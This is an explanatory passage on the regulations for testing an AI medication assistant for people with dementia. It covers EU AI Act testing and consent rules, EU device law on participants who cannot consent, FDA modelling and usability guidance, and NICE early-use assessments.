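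Providers who do test on people must meet the conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. A national authority must approve the plan, although silence for 30 days usually counts as approval. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. This last condition is difficult to meet for a medication assistant, because taking a tablet can't be reversed. Dummy tablets or a carer's check would be the obvious solutions.

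The consent rules are less clear for people who cannot decide for themselves. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires participants' freely given consent. The law allows a legal representative to withdraw a participant and to receive a copy of the consent form, which suggests that a representative may also give consent, but this is not explicit.

EU device law, which already applies to medical devices, is more explicit. It permits a clinical study on people who cannot consent only if researchers cannot obtain equally valid data from people who can consent or by other methods. A legal representative must agree, and the researchers must respect a participant's refusal. There must also be scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to participants that outweighs the risks. If a simulation proved as reliable as a trial for a particular question, this law could rule out a trial on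 such people. An unvalidated simulation does not provide equally valid data, so it does not weaken the case for a trial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some evidence from computer models of devices and the human body. Its 2023 guidance on the credibility of these models calls for more validation when a decision depends heavily on the model and a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance covers models built on physics or physiology, like the diabetes simulator, but excludes models that rely on machine learning, so it provides no accepted way to validate a user simulated by a language model.

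The FDA's 2016 guidance on how people use devices recommends that the final usability test include at least 15 real people from each distinct group of intended users, under simulated conditions of use. A device for people with dementia would therefore need participants with dementia. Even if none of the 15 makes a dangerous mistake, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes is still 18%, so this test too is better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones.

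After a product is approved for sale, a health service must still decide whether to pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on this decision. Since 2022, NICE has carried out early assessments of promising devices and digital tools that lack enough evidence for a full recommendation. It can recommend one for use while the developer collects the missing evidence. Economic models help to identify which gaps in the evidence matter most, much as value-of-information analysis does. For an assistant used by people with dementia, those gaps would probably include how often users follow wrong advice. The health service could measure this during the early-use period only if it recorded both what the assistant told users and what they did.
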